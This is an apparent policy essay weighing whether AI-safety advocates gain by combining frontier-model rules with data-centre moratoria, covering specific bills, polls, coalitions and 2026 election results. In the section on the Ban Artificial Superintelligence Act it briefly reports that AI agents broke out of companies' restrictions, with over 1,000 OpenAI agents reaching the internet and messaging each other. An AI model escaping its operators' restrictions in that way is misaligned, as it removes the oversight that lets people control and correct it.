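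A survey experiment could test whether backing a data-centre moratorium reduces the political reward for also backing binding rules for frontier models. Researchers would show voters pairs of invented candidates whose positions varied at random, with some backing one policy, some both and some neither. If support for frontier rules won a candidate six extra points when the candidate had no policy on data centres, but only two when the candidate also backed a moratorium, the moratorium would have reduced the gain by four points. If the gain was six points in both cases, a politician would have as much reason to back frontier rules after a moratorium as before one.

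## Putting several aims into one law

Premise (4) of the case for broad scope is that handling the wider effects and catastrophic risk together gets more done on both. If this is true of legislation, one law with several aims will achieve more than several laws with one aim each. An extra aim can attract supporters who would not otherwise care about the law, but it can also bring new opponents and requirements.

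### Adding votes and multiplying conditions

If three groups of 20 members in a 100-member chamber each want a different provision that nobody else wants, each provision fails 20 to 80 on its own. If the groups agree to support each other's provisions, a bill with all three gets 60 votes, the number the US Senate needs to end debate on most bills. Political scientists call this kind of agreement *vote trading*.

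The deal holds only if each group gains more from its own provision than it loses from the others. Suppose a member gains 3 points from the provision they want and loses 1 from each of the other two. The package leaves them 1 point better off, so they vote for it. If they lose 2 points from each of the other provisions, they end up 1 point worse off and vote against it. A package can also pass and do more harm than good. In the first case, the 60 supporters gain 60 points in total, while the 40 members who wanted none of the provisions lose 120.

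Adding conditions for ending a halt usually makes it less likely to end. If a halt ends only when three things have happened, and each has an independent 50% chance, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But political events are rarely independent. The majority that passes one measure may well pass the others, and a president who vetoes one may veto them all. If a single event decides all three, the chance is still 50%, so the true figure is usually between 12.5% and 50%.

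In the autumn of 2026, the Senate passed a bill that combined data-centre costs with energy permitting, after the Ratepayer Protection Act had fallen three votes short there. Combining the two subjects was not the only difference between the bills, because the later one also had stricter cost rules, which some Democrats had wanted. Both parts of the later bill concerned energy rather than frontier models.

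Legislators can also remove one part of a package and pass the rest. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that contained a moratorium on state and local AI laws, according to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and the rest of the bill became law.

The best legislative argument for combining the two subjects is that the Constitution makes a president sign or reject a whole bill. Trump said he would have signed the Ratepayer Protection Act, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), but he opposes new rules for frontier models. If one bill did both, he would have to accept the rules or reject the measure to lower electricity costs.

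Whether that gamble is worth taking depends on what one wants. In the invented example used earlier, a ratepayer bill has an 80% chance of passing and a frontier bill has a 5% chance. The last column gives the minimum chance of passing at which a combined bill would do as well as the two separate bills.

| Weight on frontier rules | Weight on household bills | Value of two separate bills | Value of the package if it passes | Chance the package needs |
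|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1.25 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 2 | 42.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |

Someone who cares mostly about catastrophic risk should accept a combined package even if it is unlikely to pass, but someone who cares only about household bills should refuse unless it is at least as likely to pass as a separate law on those bills. The people with the popular cause therefore take most of the risk that the package fails, and they have little reason to agree unless they get something in return.

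### One instrument for several targets

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) that a government generally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets. An instrument is something a government can set, such as a tax rate.

Suppose a region's electricity bills would stay level if companies built up to half of their planned data centres, its rivers could supply 90% of them, and slowing frontier training to a safe pace would require cutting construction to 10% of the plan. A government that relied on a single construction cap would have to set it at 10% to meet all three aims, and would give up data centres that harmed neither bills nor rivers. It could instead pursue each aim separately, with a rule on electricity rates, a water permit and a limit on training.

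Tinbergen's rule calls for at least as many policy instruments as goals, but one law can contain several instruments, such as an electricity rate rule, a water permit and a limit on AI training. The rule is therefore an objection to using a halt on data center construction to meet every goal. It doesn't settle whether the better instruments belong in one law or three.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, clause by clause

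Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the Moratorium Act in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced it in the House in June with nine cosponsors. The House bill went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9442*, 2026). A bill that covers more subjects can be sent to more committees, and each of them can delay it.

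The Act defines an "artificial intelligence data center" as a site, or a group of connected sites under common control, that meets either of two tests. The first covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale". The second covers sites that exceed 20 megawatts and have equipment that either is liquid-cooled or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one server rack. The first test has no minimum size, so a developer could not be sure of escaping the halt by splitting a large site into 17-megawatt pieces, but the Act does not define "at scale". The second test does not mention AI, and Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, objects in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that it would also catch ordinary cloud computing.

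Under the halt, companies could not start or continue building or upgrading these sites. This is stricter than a ban on new permits because it would also stop work on half-built sites. Depending on what "upgrading" means, it might also prevent owners from replacing old chips with faster ones. How much the halt would slow the development of frontier models depends mostly on where the chips go instead.

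The halt would last until Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure eight things. Ocasio-Cortez's House bill and Sanders's Senate bill both group these under safety, workers, and the effects of data centres built after the halt.

| The laws must ensure that | Officials could check | Harder to settle |
|---|---|---|
| the government approves AI products before release | whether the review took place | whether an approved product is safe for humanity's future |
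| policies prevent displacement by AI | whether the policies exist | whether AI caused a missing job |
| AI companies share their wealth with the public | payments | how much is enough |
| new data centres do not raise consumers' bills | who paid for the substation | the effect on capacity prices |
| they do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | emissions and water use | how any site on a gas-fired grid could pass |
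| affected communities can approve or reject them | whether a vote took place | who counts as affected |
| they receive no subsidy | grants and tax breaks | whether a cheap electricity rate counts |
| they create union jobs with strong standards | wages and labour agreements | very little |

The last three conditions are the easiest to verify, and none of them concerns catastrophic risk. What the conditions on bills and climate would prohibit depends on how strictly one reads them. Almost any large data centre on a grid with little spare capacity raises the capacity price a little, so a strict reading would prohibit it even if it paid for its own substation. A loose reading would allow nearly everything.

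The safety condition, approval before release, would go much further than California's SB 53, which lets developers release a model without permission. But reviewers can only run the tests that exist. Current tests measure fairly well whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but none shows that a model will never escape human control. The condition also applies only to public release, while some of the risks that worry safety researchers come from models that companies use only internally.

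The Act does not name anyone to decide whether a law has met its eight conditions. The law must expressly end the moratorium, so Congress would judge its own work. A later Congress could also end the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The conditions are therefore closer to a statement of what the sponsors want than to a binding requirement, and they work by giving technology companies a reason to want legislation.

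If Congress insisted on the conditions, the halt could be long. Suppose each of the three groups has an independent 50% chance of becoming law in any two-year Congress and stays law once passed. The expected wait for all three is then about six years, compared with four for a single group. Supporters who want to slow AI may welcome the extra time, but those who want the safety review soon have reason to worry. A company willing to accept the review would still face the halt until Congress agreed on sharing wealth, and might lobby for repeal instead.

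Senator Raphael Warnock's proposal for Georgia avoids this problem. As Newsweek describes it, the state would lift its moratorium project by project, for developers that do not raise bills, cause pollution or use non-disclosure agreements. A developer can meet those conditions without waiting for a legislature to solve other problems. This design works only for local harms, because a developer can't meet a condition about how the whole country governs frontier models.

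The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, and would let the Secretary issue subpoenas and inspect sites. The eleven required items include water, energy, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and subsidies, but not the number or type of chips or what they are computing. Energy use is the only required item that a frontier safety regulator would need. The reporting clause would take effect immediately and depends on nothing else in the bill, so Congress could easily pass it alone.

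The Act would require the Commerce Department to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The United States would not have such laws when the Act took effect. Few countries, if any, seem to have federal approval of AI products, wealth-sharing and a local veto on data centres, so the clause would begin as a nearly complete ban, even on exports to allies. Purser argues that American leverage over chips is shrinking and that Congress should not use it to ask other countries to adopt American labour and environmental priorities.

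### Whether safety was the aim or the decoration

Purser calls the conditions "a progressive policy grab bag" and thinks that tackling many problems with one unwieldy solution makes it less likely that any will be addressed. According to the article, Sanders's fear of AI is sincere, but an earlier statement of his put the environment and electricity costs first, then jobs, and safety last.

A reader replied in Asterisk that the newer announcement had the opposite order. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) does describe the bill in its first sentence as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". The reader also quoted the export controls as mentioning "existential risks", but the bill's export clause does not contain that wording and only refers back to the three groups of conditions. Purser answered that the parts of the bill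 with legal effect emphasise labour and resources as much as the earlier statement did.

The bill's list of findings, which has no legal force, gives some support to both. Of its first ten entries, six are predictions that AI will replace workers, one is Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and only one concerns electricity. A second list consists entirely of calls for regulation or a pause to protect humanity, which suggests that safety is more than decoration in the bill.

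The emphasis has shifted since March, however. The March announcement promised safeguards for "the future of humanity". Three months later, the same sentence in Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". The text of the bill did not change. At a Food & Water Watch press conference in November, members urged Congress to pass it. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine on energy costs, the strained grid and dirty air and water.

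Through vote trading, members can support the same bill for different reasons. Those reasons matter when negotiators have to drop something. If most supporters joined because of electricity prices, they are unlikely to hold out for a review of frontier models once they are offered a rule on electricity rates.

Outside supporters also pick one aim each. AI Now Institute bases its case on utility bills and on developers' ability to move to the next district. It cites the Sanders bill as a strong example but recommends something different, a time-limited moratorium during which states and utility commissions would write their own rules, with a guarantee that federal law would not override them. Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* bases its case on the concentration of wealth and cites a projection by Sanders's committee staff that automation could destroy nearly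 100 million American jobs in ten years.

Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* makes the libertarian case against the bill. It argues that AI companies profit by selling people something worth more than its price, that a moratorium would give China the lead, and that towns can already turn data centres away. A national moratorium would also block data centres in towns that want the tax revenue. This last point is a good one, and the bill's sponsors partly accept it, since they want communities to have the final say after the moratorium ends. Two Democratic senators also attacked the moratorium. John Fetterman called it "China First", and Mark Warner called it "idiocy".

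### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

By September Sanders had a separate bill for safety. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has nothing on jobs, electricity or water. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* lists its main parts:

- a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity;
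- a pause in advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department has written rules;
- prison terms of up to 20 years;
- a policy of seeking international agreements.

The sponsors' reasons had also changed. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites incidents in which AI agents broke out of companies' restrictions. In one, over 1,000 agents at OpenAI reached the internet and exchanged messages.

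Sanders had already proposed a separate bill for another of the moratorium's aims. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes his June proposal for a 50% tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to set up a public wealth fund. André Carson, who cosponsored the moratorium in the House, also has a narrower bill on openness in choosing data-centre sites, according to his office's *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill*. Supporters of the package evidently do not see it as the only way to pass its parts.

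Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass even though it was limited to safety and several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and might accept a pause of several years, but opposes the bill because the ban is permanent.

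A bill with one aim can therefore still contain several measures, and one of them can drive away an ally who likes the rest. Casar seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that in November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) and thought it might win Republican votes.

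Reason objects mainly to the ban's wording. The bill also prohibits any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Its sponsors said in September that existing models could automate such research. By their description, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use, although Casar has said that it would not pause all AI. A skinny bill would have to define this ability more carefully, which may be harder than getting the votes to pass it.

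### Experiments with climate policy

Climate campaigners argued over the same question before AI campaigners did. Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes tested it in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US* (2020). They showed about 2,500 Americans policy packages with randomly varied parts to measure how each part affected support for the whole package. Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee made people more likely to support a package that also cut emissions.

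Lukas Fesenfeld and colleagues found something similar in China, Germany and the United States in *Policy packaging can make food system transformation feasible* (2020). People accepted costly measures to reduce meat consumption more readily when the package also contained measures they liked.

These results suggest that people judge a package partly by the parts they like most. Combining aims should help frontier safety, because voters worry more about jobs and household bills than about catastrophe. A law that covered jobs and bills as well as model testing would probably poll better than one that covered only testing.

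But people in a survey read a short neutral description and hear no arguments against it. The Green New Deal was a plan to combat climate change together with jobs and social programmes. Abel Gustafson and colleagues, in *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (2019), found that 64% of Republican voters supported its ideas in December 2018, when few had heard of it. By April 2019, after Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a resolution on it and conservative media had attacked it, support had fallen to 44%. Frontier safety had support from both parties in 2026, so it has more to lose from such a change than a cause that one party already opposed. Purser makes the same point about the moratorium, but adds that the moratorium could instead push Republicans to think harder about AI.

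AI policy also differs from climate policy in who pays. Climate policy raises some people's costs, and a job guarantee can compensate them. The cost of testing frontier models falls mainly on a few companies, and a rate rule for data centres raises costs for many of the same companies. A bill combining the two might therefore gain supporters without making many new opponents. A halt on construction, however, would also take work from electricians and builders, whose unions have often supported data centres. Promising union jobs after the halt would do little for people who are out of work during it.

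The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 combined clean-energy subsidies with lower drug prices and cheaper health insurance, and it passed the Senate 51 to 50. In 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of the clean-energy tax credits early but left Medicare's power to negotiate drug prices in place. The popular health measures may have helped the climate measures pass, but they did not prevent the later cuts.

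### One executive order and four California bills

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was about as broad as AI policy has been in the United States. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. It also covered workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and competition. Its energy provisions mainly concerned how AI could improve the grid, not how much power AI would use.

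President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their 2024 platform, complaining that the order hindered innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The second complaint fits the order's civil rights provisions better than its rules on reporting training runs, so the order's breadth may have hurt its safety rules.

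The case is weaker evidence against combining aims than it looks, because a separate order did little better. Biden signed one on data centres and clean power six days before leaving office, and Trump revoked it that July. Trump could also have kept the broader order's safety reporting and dropped the rest. The broader order does show that combining aims helps less when one person decides. A president needs no votes to sign an order, so extra aims cannot win any, and the next president can revoke it alone.

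California's legislature handled similar subjects separately in 2025, and passed all four of these bills:

| Bill | What it would do | Governor Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers | signed |
| SB 7 | require notice when employers use algorithms to make decisions about workers, and limit firing by algorithm | vetoed |
| AB 93 | make data centres report expected and actual water use | vetoed |
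| SB 57 | let the utility regulator study whether data centres shift costs to other customers | signed |

SB 57 began as a plan for a special electricity rate, but legislators reduced it to a study. In his veto messages, Newsom called the restrictions in SB 7 too broad and objected to the rigid reporting requirements in AB 93.

If the four had been one bill, Newsom would have had to accept or reject all of it, because a California governor can strike out individual items only in spending measures. SB 53 would have become law only if he wanted it enough to accept two measures he disliked. He had vetoed a stronger frontier bill, SB 1047, the year before, which suggests that he would have been willing to lose SB 53 too. Each bill had the votes to pass separately, so combining them would not have helped in the legislature and would have risked a veto of all four.

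Supporters of broad scope can reply that workers and water users got almost nothing from the separate bills, while the frontier bill became law. Newsom signed SB 53 about two weeks before vetoing the other two, and having already acted on AI may have made it easier to reject them. This would reverse Masley's worry, since catastrophic risk would be the subject that lets a politician claim to have acted. Newsom's veto messages give other reasons, and one governor's decisions cannot show which reasons mattered.

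Combining the bills might not have been legal anyway. Most state constitutions, including California's, limit each statute to one subject, though Congress has no such rule. California's courts read the limit generously and might have accepted "artificial intelligence" as a subject, but a clause on water use by data centres that mostly stream video would have been harder to defend.

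## Alliances between safety advocates and opponents of data centres

Safety advocates and opponents of data centres can campaign together without combining their bills. Premise (4) of the case for broad scope can therefore be applied to campaigns, as the claim that each group gets more of what it wants by working with the other. Whether this is true depends partly on what keeps the two groups allied.

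### A shared demand or a shared word

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle gave a classic example of two groups making the same demand for different reasons. Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers wanted the same laws because they sold alcohol illegally and did not want competition from legal sellers. Neither group had to accept the other's reasons, and both knew exactly which law they were asking for.

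Other alliances form around a word that their members understand differently. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls these *conflationary alliances* in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. Over about ten years, Critch asked some thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". Their answers ranged from introspection to a sense of where their limbs were, and most were surprised by the others' answers. Nearly all agreed that consciousness was valuable. Critch argues that such an alliance is large because its members misunderstand each other, and that they resist attempts to define the word because a definition would split the alliance. The interviews were informal and Critch reported them from memory, so they are weak evidence about consciousness, but the idea is useful without them.

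Critch mentions "safety" as another word that may work this way, but doesn't argue the case. A researcher may want AI that cannot escape human control, a parent may want a chatbot that does not harm a teenager, and someone who lives beside a gas turbine may want clean air. All three can applaud a speech about making AI safe. If a senator then offers a bill on testing frontier models, it does nothing for the parent or the person beside the turbine. One way to test an alliance is to write its demand in enough detail for an official to enforce, and see who still signs.

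| Demand | What residents get | What safety advocates get |
|---|---|---|
| A county bans large data centres | the site stays away | almost nothing, unless the site would have trained frontier models |
| A public register of large sites | early notice of what a site will use | a list of places where frontier training could happen |
| A national halt with export controls | no new sites for now | perhaps some months of delay |
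| Mandatory tests of frontier models | nothing directly | much of what they want |

Both sides could demand the register and the national halt. The other two demands would each serve only one side, so helping to win them would make sense for the other side only if it got something in return later.

### How large the opposition is

Teirstein and Yoder, in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, count more than 800 groups in 49 states that oppose some 1,500 planned data centres. They report that at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, stalled or failed in the first three months of 2026. According to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*, developers cancelled at least 25 projects in all of 2025, and nearly 100 faced some opposition. The figures of 75 and 25 are not quite comparable, because the first includes stalled projects, which may still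 go ahead.

These totals probably overstate what the campaigns achieve. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, observe that opponents seem to do best against early-stage proposals that might never have gone ahead. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has 3,000 people, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and got a settlement that let them build.

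Registered voters have turned quickly against data centres near them. They were about equally split when Heatmap asked in August 2025, but by May 2026, 71% were opposed and 21% in favour. A Gallup poll found that 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans opposed building AI data centres locally. Teirstein and Yoder cite other survey data in which conservative Republicans (53%) were more likely than moderate ones (44%) to oppose a local data centre, which puts conservatives closer to Democrats.

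Fortune (2026) reports that 23% of Americans think there might be a data centre near their home, including 8% who know for sure. According to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), the Pew Research Center found in April that living near an existing or planned data centre has little effect on people's views.

### What the opponents object to

The Pew result suggests that people living near data centres feel much the same about them as people elsewhere, so the objection may be about more than the buildings themselves. Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026) describes data centres as a stand-in for anxieties about AI, jobs and inequality. Masley thinks years of alarming news stories about water and power explain the backlash better. Those stories reached people everywhere, so the Pew result fits either explanation.

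Gallup's poll is the best evidence on the question, because it let opponents give reasons in their own words. Semafor reported that half mentioned the drain on resources such as water and energy, 22% quality of life and one in five higher costs. Gallup put 14% under negative views of AI and 13% under specific concerns about it. Masley points out that the two groups may overlap, so between 14% and 27% mentioned AI at all. These include people who think AI is useless or fear for their jobs, so the share who named catastrophic risk must be smaller still, which matches the Heatmap poll.

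People answer differently when a pollster suggests AI as a reason. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people how far each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced their judgement. Close to 80% of opponents said all five had. Some respondents probably agree with whatever a survey offers them, but the result suggests that many opponents would listen to an argument about AI, although they would not raise it themselves.

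Masley also notes that Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular buildings in the polls, which suggests that people don't oppose data centres to punish technology companies. Only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google and 8% of Amazon. However, an "AI data centre" polls noticeably worse than a traditional one, so AI accounts for some of the hostility.

### The case for joining

The first argument for an alliance is that opponents of data centres far outnumber the people who turn out for AI safety protests. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, where organisers demanded an end to the AI race. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. If each of the 800 groups opposing data centres has only ten active members, they have 8,000 in total.

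Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, says that the people an issue affects most will fight hardest over it. McCoy thinks safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with such people, and attributes the problems with data centres, jobs and surveillance to a single cause, which is that a few investors and executives answer to nobody.

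A data centre also gives campaigners a specific target. A planning board meets on a known date and can refuse permission, and campaigners learn within months whether they have won. Campaigners against catastrophic risk rarely get such a clear result, and people tend to leave campaigns that never seem to win.

John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, says his own priority is preventing extinction but that advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". The commentator Anton Leicht expects a popular movement to drop catastrophic risk in favour of causes that draw crowds. He also expects it to damage the credibility of safety advocates' experts and the wide but vague public support that already exists for regulation.

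Supporters of the alliance answer that there is little to lose, because a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. This argument has weakened since the article appeared in the spring, because by September senators were negotiating a frontier bill, and opponents of data centres had little to do with it.

### Party association

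Frontier safety has sponsors in both parties, and safety advocates could lose one party's support by joining a cause that voters associate with the other. Teirstein and Yoder cite the campaign against fracking, which breaks underground rock with high-pressure water to release gas, as a warning. Many Republicans opposed fracking at first. New York banned it in 2014, and Alex Beauchamp, who campaigned for the ban at Food & Water Watch, expected other states to follow. But the gas industry and Republican officials presented the campaign as a green attack on energy and working-class communities, and only five states have a ban today. Beauchamp says the fight over data centres feels like the early days of the fracking campaign.

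Opposition to data centres has so far been unusually mixed politically. In Box Elder County, Utah, where Donald Trump won nearly 80% of the vote in 2024, conservative residents are fighting a 40,000-acre project over its possible effects on the Great Salt Lake. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes a backlash that has put Sanders, a socialist senator, and Bannon, Trump's former strategist, on the same side. A safety group that joined the Box Elder residents would be unlikely to look left-wing.

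National politicians are a bigger risk than local groups. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in 2026. That could make the issue a Democratic one, though Republicans might compete for it instead. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, urged Republicans to win back the subject of AI safety by 2028 by putting Trump's AI accord into law (*Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer, 2026).

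### False claims and trust

Masley's main objection is about honesty. A listener can check a claim about a town's water in an afternoon but cannot check whether AI will escape human control in ten years, so they have to judge the second claim by how reliable the speaker has been on claims like the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a group is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 5% of a careful group's checkable claims are false, compared with 50% of a careless group's. If the listener finds that one claim is false, the chance that the group is careful drops from 50% to 9%. The next four claims they check must all be true to bring it back above 50%.

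Exaggerating a site's water use damages a residents' group's reputation as much as a safety group's, but the residents need to be trusted only until the planning board votes, while safety advocates need to be trusted for decades, and on claims that sound like science fiction. Masley adds that false claims attract people who don't mind them. False claims can also support the belief that AI is a useless waste, and people who believe that will not worry about what AI might become able to do.

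Safety advocates could join the campaign against data centres without repeating its errors, but keeping to the truth takes work. Some complaints about data centres are true, and Masley calls xAI's turbines in Memphis one of the biggest real problems that any recent data centre has caused. Masley knows of no safety group that spreads the bad statistics. But Masley once wrote that voters' support for a data centre had jumped by 31 points when they learned that it would recycle its water, and retracted the claim after a commenter pointed out that the figure was the share of people who said they had become more supportive.

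Honest allies may still disagree about what to demand. Masley thinks that most towns would choose to allow data centres if they knew all the costs and benefits. A safety advocate who agrees cannot sincerely campaign for a local ban, even if that would help the alliance, but could sincerely ask for the public register.

### After a local victory

When developers withdrew their proposal for a data centre in Howell Township, residents had what they wanted. A safety advocate who had helped them would have gained little, since the developers could build elsewhere. Residents may also stop campaigning once they have won locally.

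The polls suggest that only part of the opposition might leave after a local victory. Most people who dislike data centres do not live near one, so a victory in one town does not satisfy them, and Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* reports that most Americans want a national halt. Safety advocates are attracted by the opposition's size and energy, but the energy comes largely from the neighbours, who may leave once they win. The wider public would remain but does little beyond voting, so an alliance with it would look more like an election campaign than a residents' group.

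### Buildings and corporate power

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) consider the opponents' complaints legitimate but worry that a focus on buildings hides the companies' real aim, which is to capture the value that whole industries now create, from software to legal services. The companies can withstand losing some planning disputes, and may even prefer arguing about how fast they build to arguing about how hospitals and schools should use their products.

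Schneier and Sanders make another distraction argument, in which corporate power is the neglected problem. They want taxes on AI computation, state regulation, publicly controlled AI and public financing of elections. They would also be awkward partners for safety advocates, because they regard the argument over "AI safety" between political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI as mostly marketing. They think both companies profit from the idea that their products are immensely powerful.

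They offer no direct evidence that companies welcome the fight over data centres. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, report that technology shares fell after the November elections on fears of slower construction, which suggests otherwise. Still, a company could dislike the fight but find it less threatening than a tax. The tax might suit all three groups, because it would charge companies for some of their external costs, make large training runs more expensive and give the public some of the profit.

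### The letter of 16 September

A broad alliance has already agreed on a narrow demand. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders about the frontier legislation under negotiation, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group. They made three main requests:

- the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI;
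- independent auditors should evaluate advanced models, and companies should have no choice about it;
- federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

Fewer than half of the signatories are mainly AI safety groups, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The others include Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies, the democracy group Common Cause, and Common Sense Media, which works on children and technology. All the signatories endorsed the statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

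The requests are specific enough to enforce. The letter does not mention electricity, water, jobs or data centres, although one signatory, Public Citizen, also campaigns on data centres. The groups say that whistleblowers and children's chatbots deserve attention, but leave them out of their minimum requests. Members with wide interests evidently do not always widen a coalition's demands, and this is the best evidence against Leicht's prediction.

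The letter is limited evidence, though. It shows that consumer and democracy groups will support frontier rules, but not whether opponents of data centres would, because no union, environmental organisation or residents' group signed. Signing a letter also takes little effort. The third request probably helped to recruit members, because a federal law that overrode state AI laws could also remove state protections for children and consumers. The letter did not produce a law, since the Senate talks stalled two weeks later.

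### When allies change the demand

*Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes an alliance that went less well for American environmentalists in the 1970s. A power station could meet the original limit on sulphur pollution either by burning low-sulphur coal, mostly from the West, or by installing *scrubbers*, machines that remove sulphur from the smoke. Eastern mining companies and miners' unions, whose coal was high in sulphur, joined some environmental groups in supporting a rule that in effect required scrubbers on every new coal plant. Eastern mines kept their customers, but new plants became more expensive, which gave utilities a reason to keep old, dirty ones running. Ackerman and Hassler argued that the air in some regions would be worse as a result.

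Safety advocates could make the same kind of exchange if they first sought a limit on frontier training and then settled for a limit on data centres. The Moratorium Act's sponsors moved partly in that direction between their March and June announcements.

Opponents can also try to split an alliance by offering concessions to some of its members. In June 2025, groups concerned with children, musicians, consumers and catastrophic risk were all fighting the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and artists. Safety advocates would have gained little from those exemptions. The alliance held because child-safety groups and others considered the exemptions too weak, and Blackburn abandoned the deal within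 about a day. The Senate then removed the moratorium. A better offer to the child-safety groups might have left the safety advocates on their own.

### What the November 2026 elections showed

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and the industry won only one. That was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some Ohio towns, such as Conneaut and Sunbury, banned sites that use more than 25 megawatts, and others, such as Urbana and Piqua, banned data centres outright. These results show that the opposition can win local votes in very different places. The measures concerned buildings rather than the models inside them, so the results are not evidence of whether the same voters want rules for frontier AI.

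Candidates' results are harder to interpret. *The AI factions*, a Higher Ground Institute guide (Gage, 2026), puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million. Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

| Spending | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, with money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president | light federal rules that override state laws | lost all three competitive races it entered |
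| Public First, with money from Anthropic | binding rules for frontier developers | its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | make AI companies' money a liability for candidates | all 11 of their targets lost |

Party affiliation explains most of this. Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and most of the 11 targets were Republicans. Public First backed candidates of both parties with the same aim, and their results largely followed their party. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits the Democrats' victories to voters' anxiety about AI.

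In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, which seems to support The Information. But the question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show how many voters had frontier models in mind. Voters can also call several issues "major" and still vote for their usual party.

Primaries remove the effect of party, because the candidates belong to the same one. Before November, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and one had lost. Every candidate backed by Public First had won except Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law and lost a congressional primary after Leading the Future opposed him. Both groups may have chosen candidates who were likely to win anyway. Bores's loss is still a reason to doubt that a record on frontier safety is enough to win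 an election.

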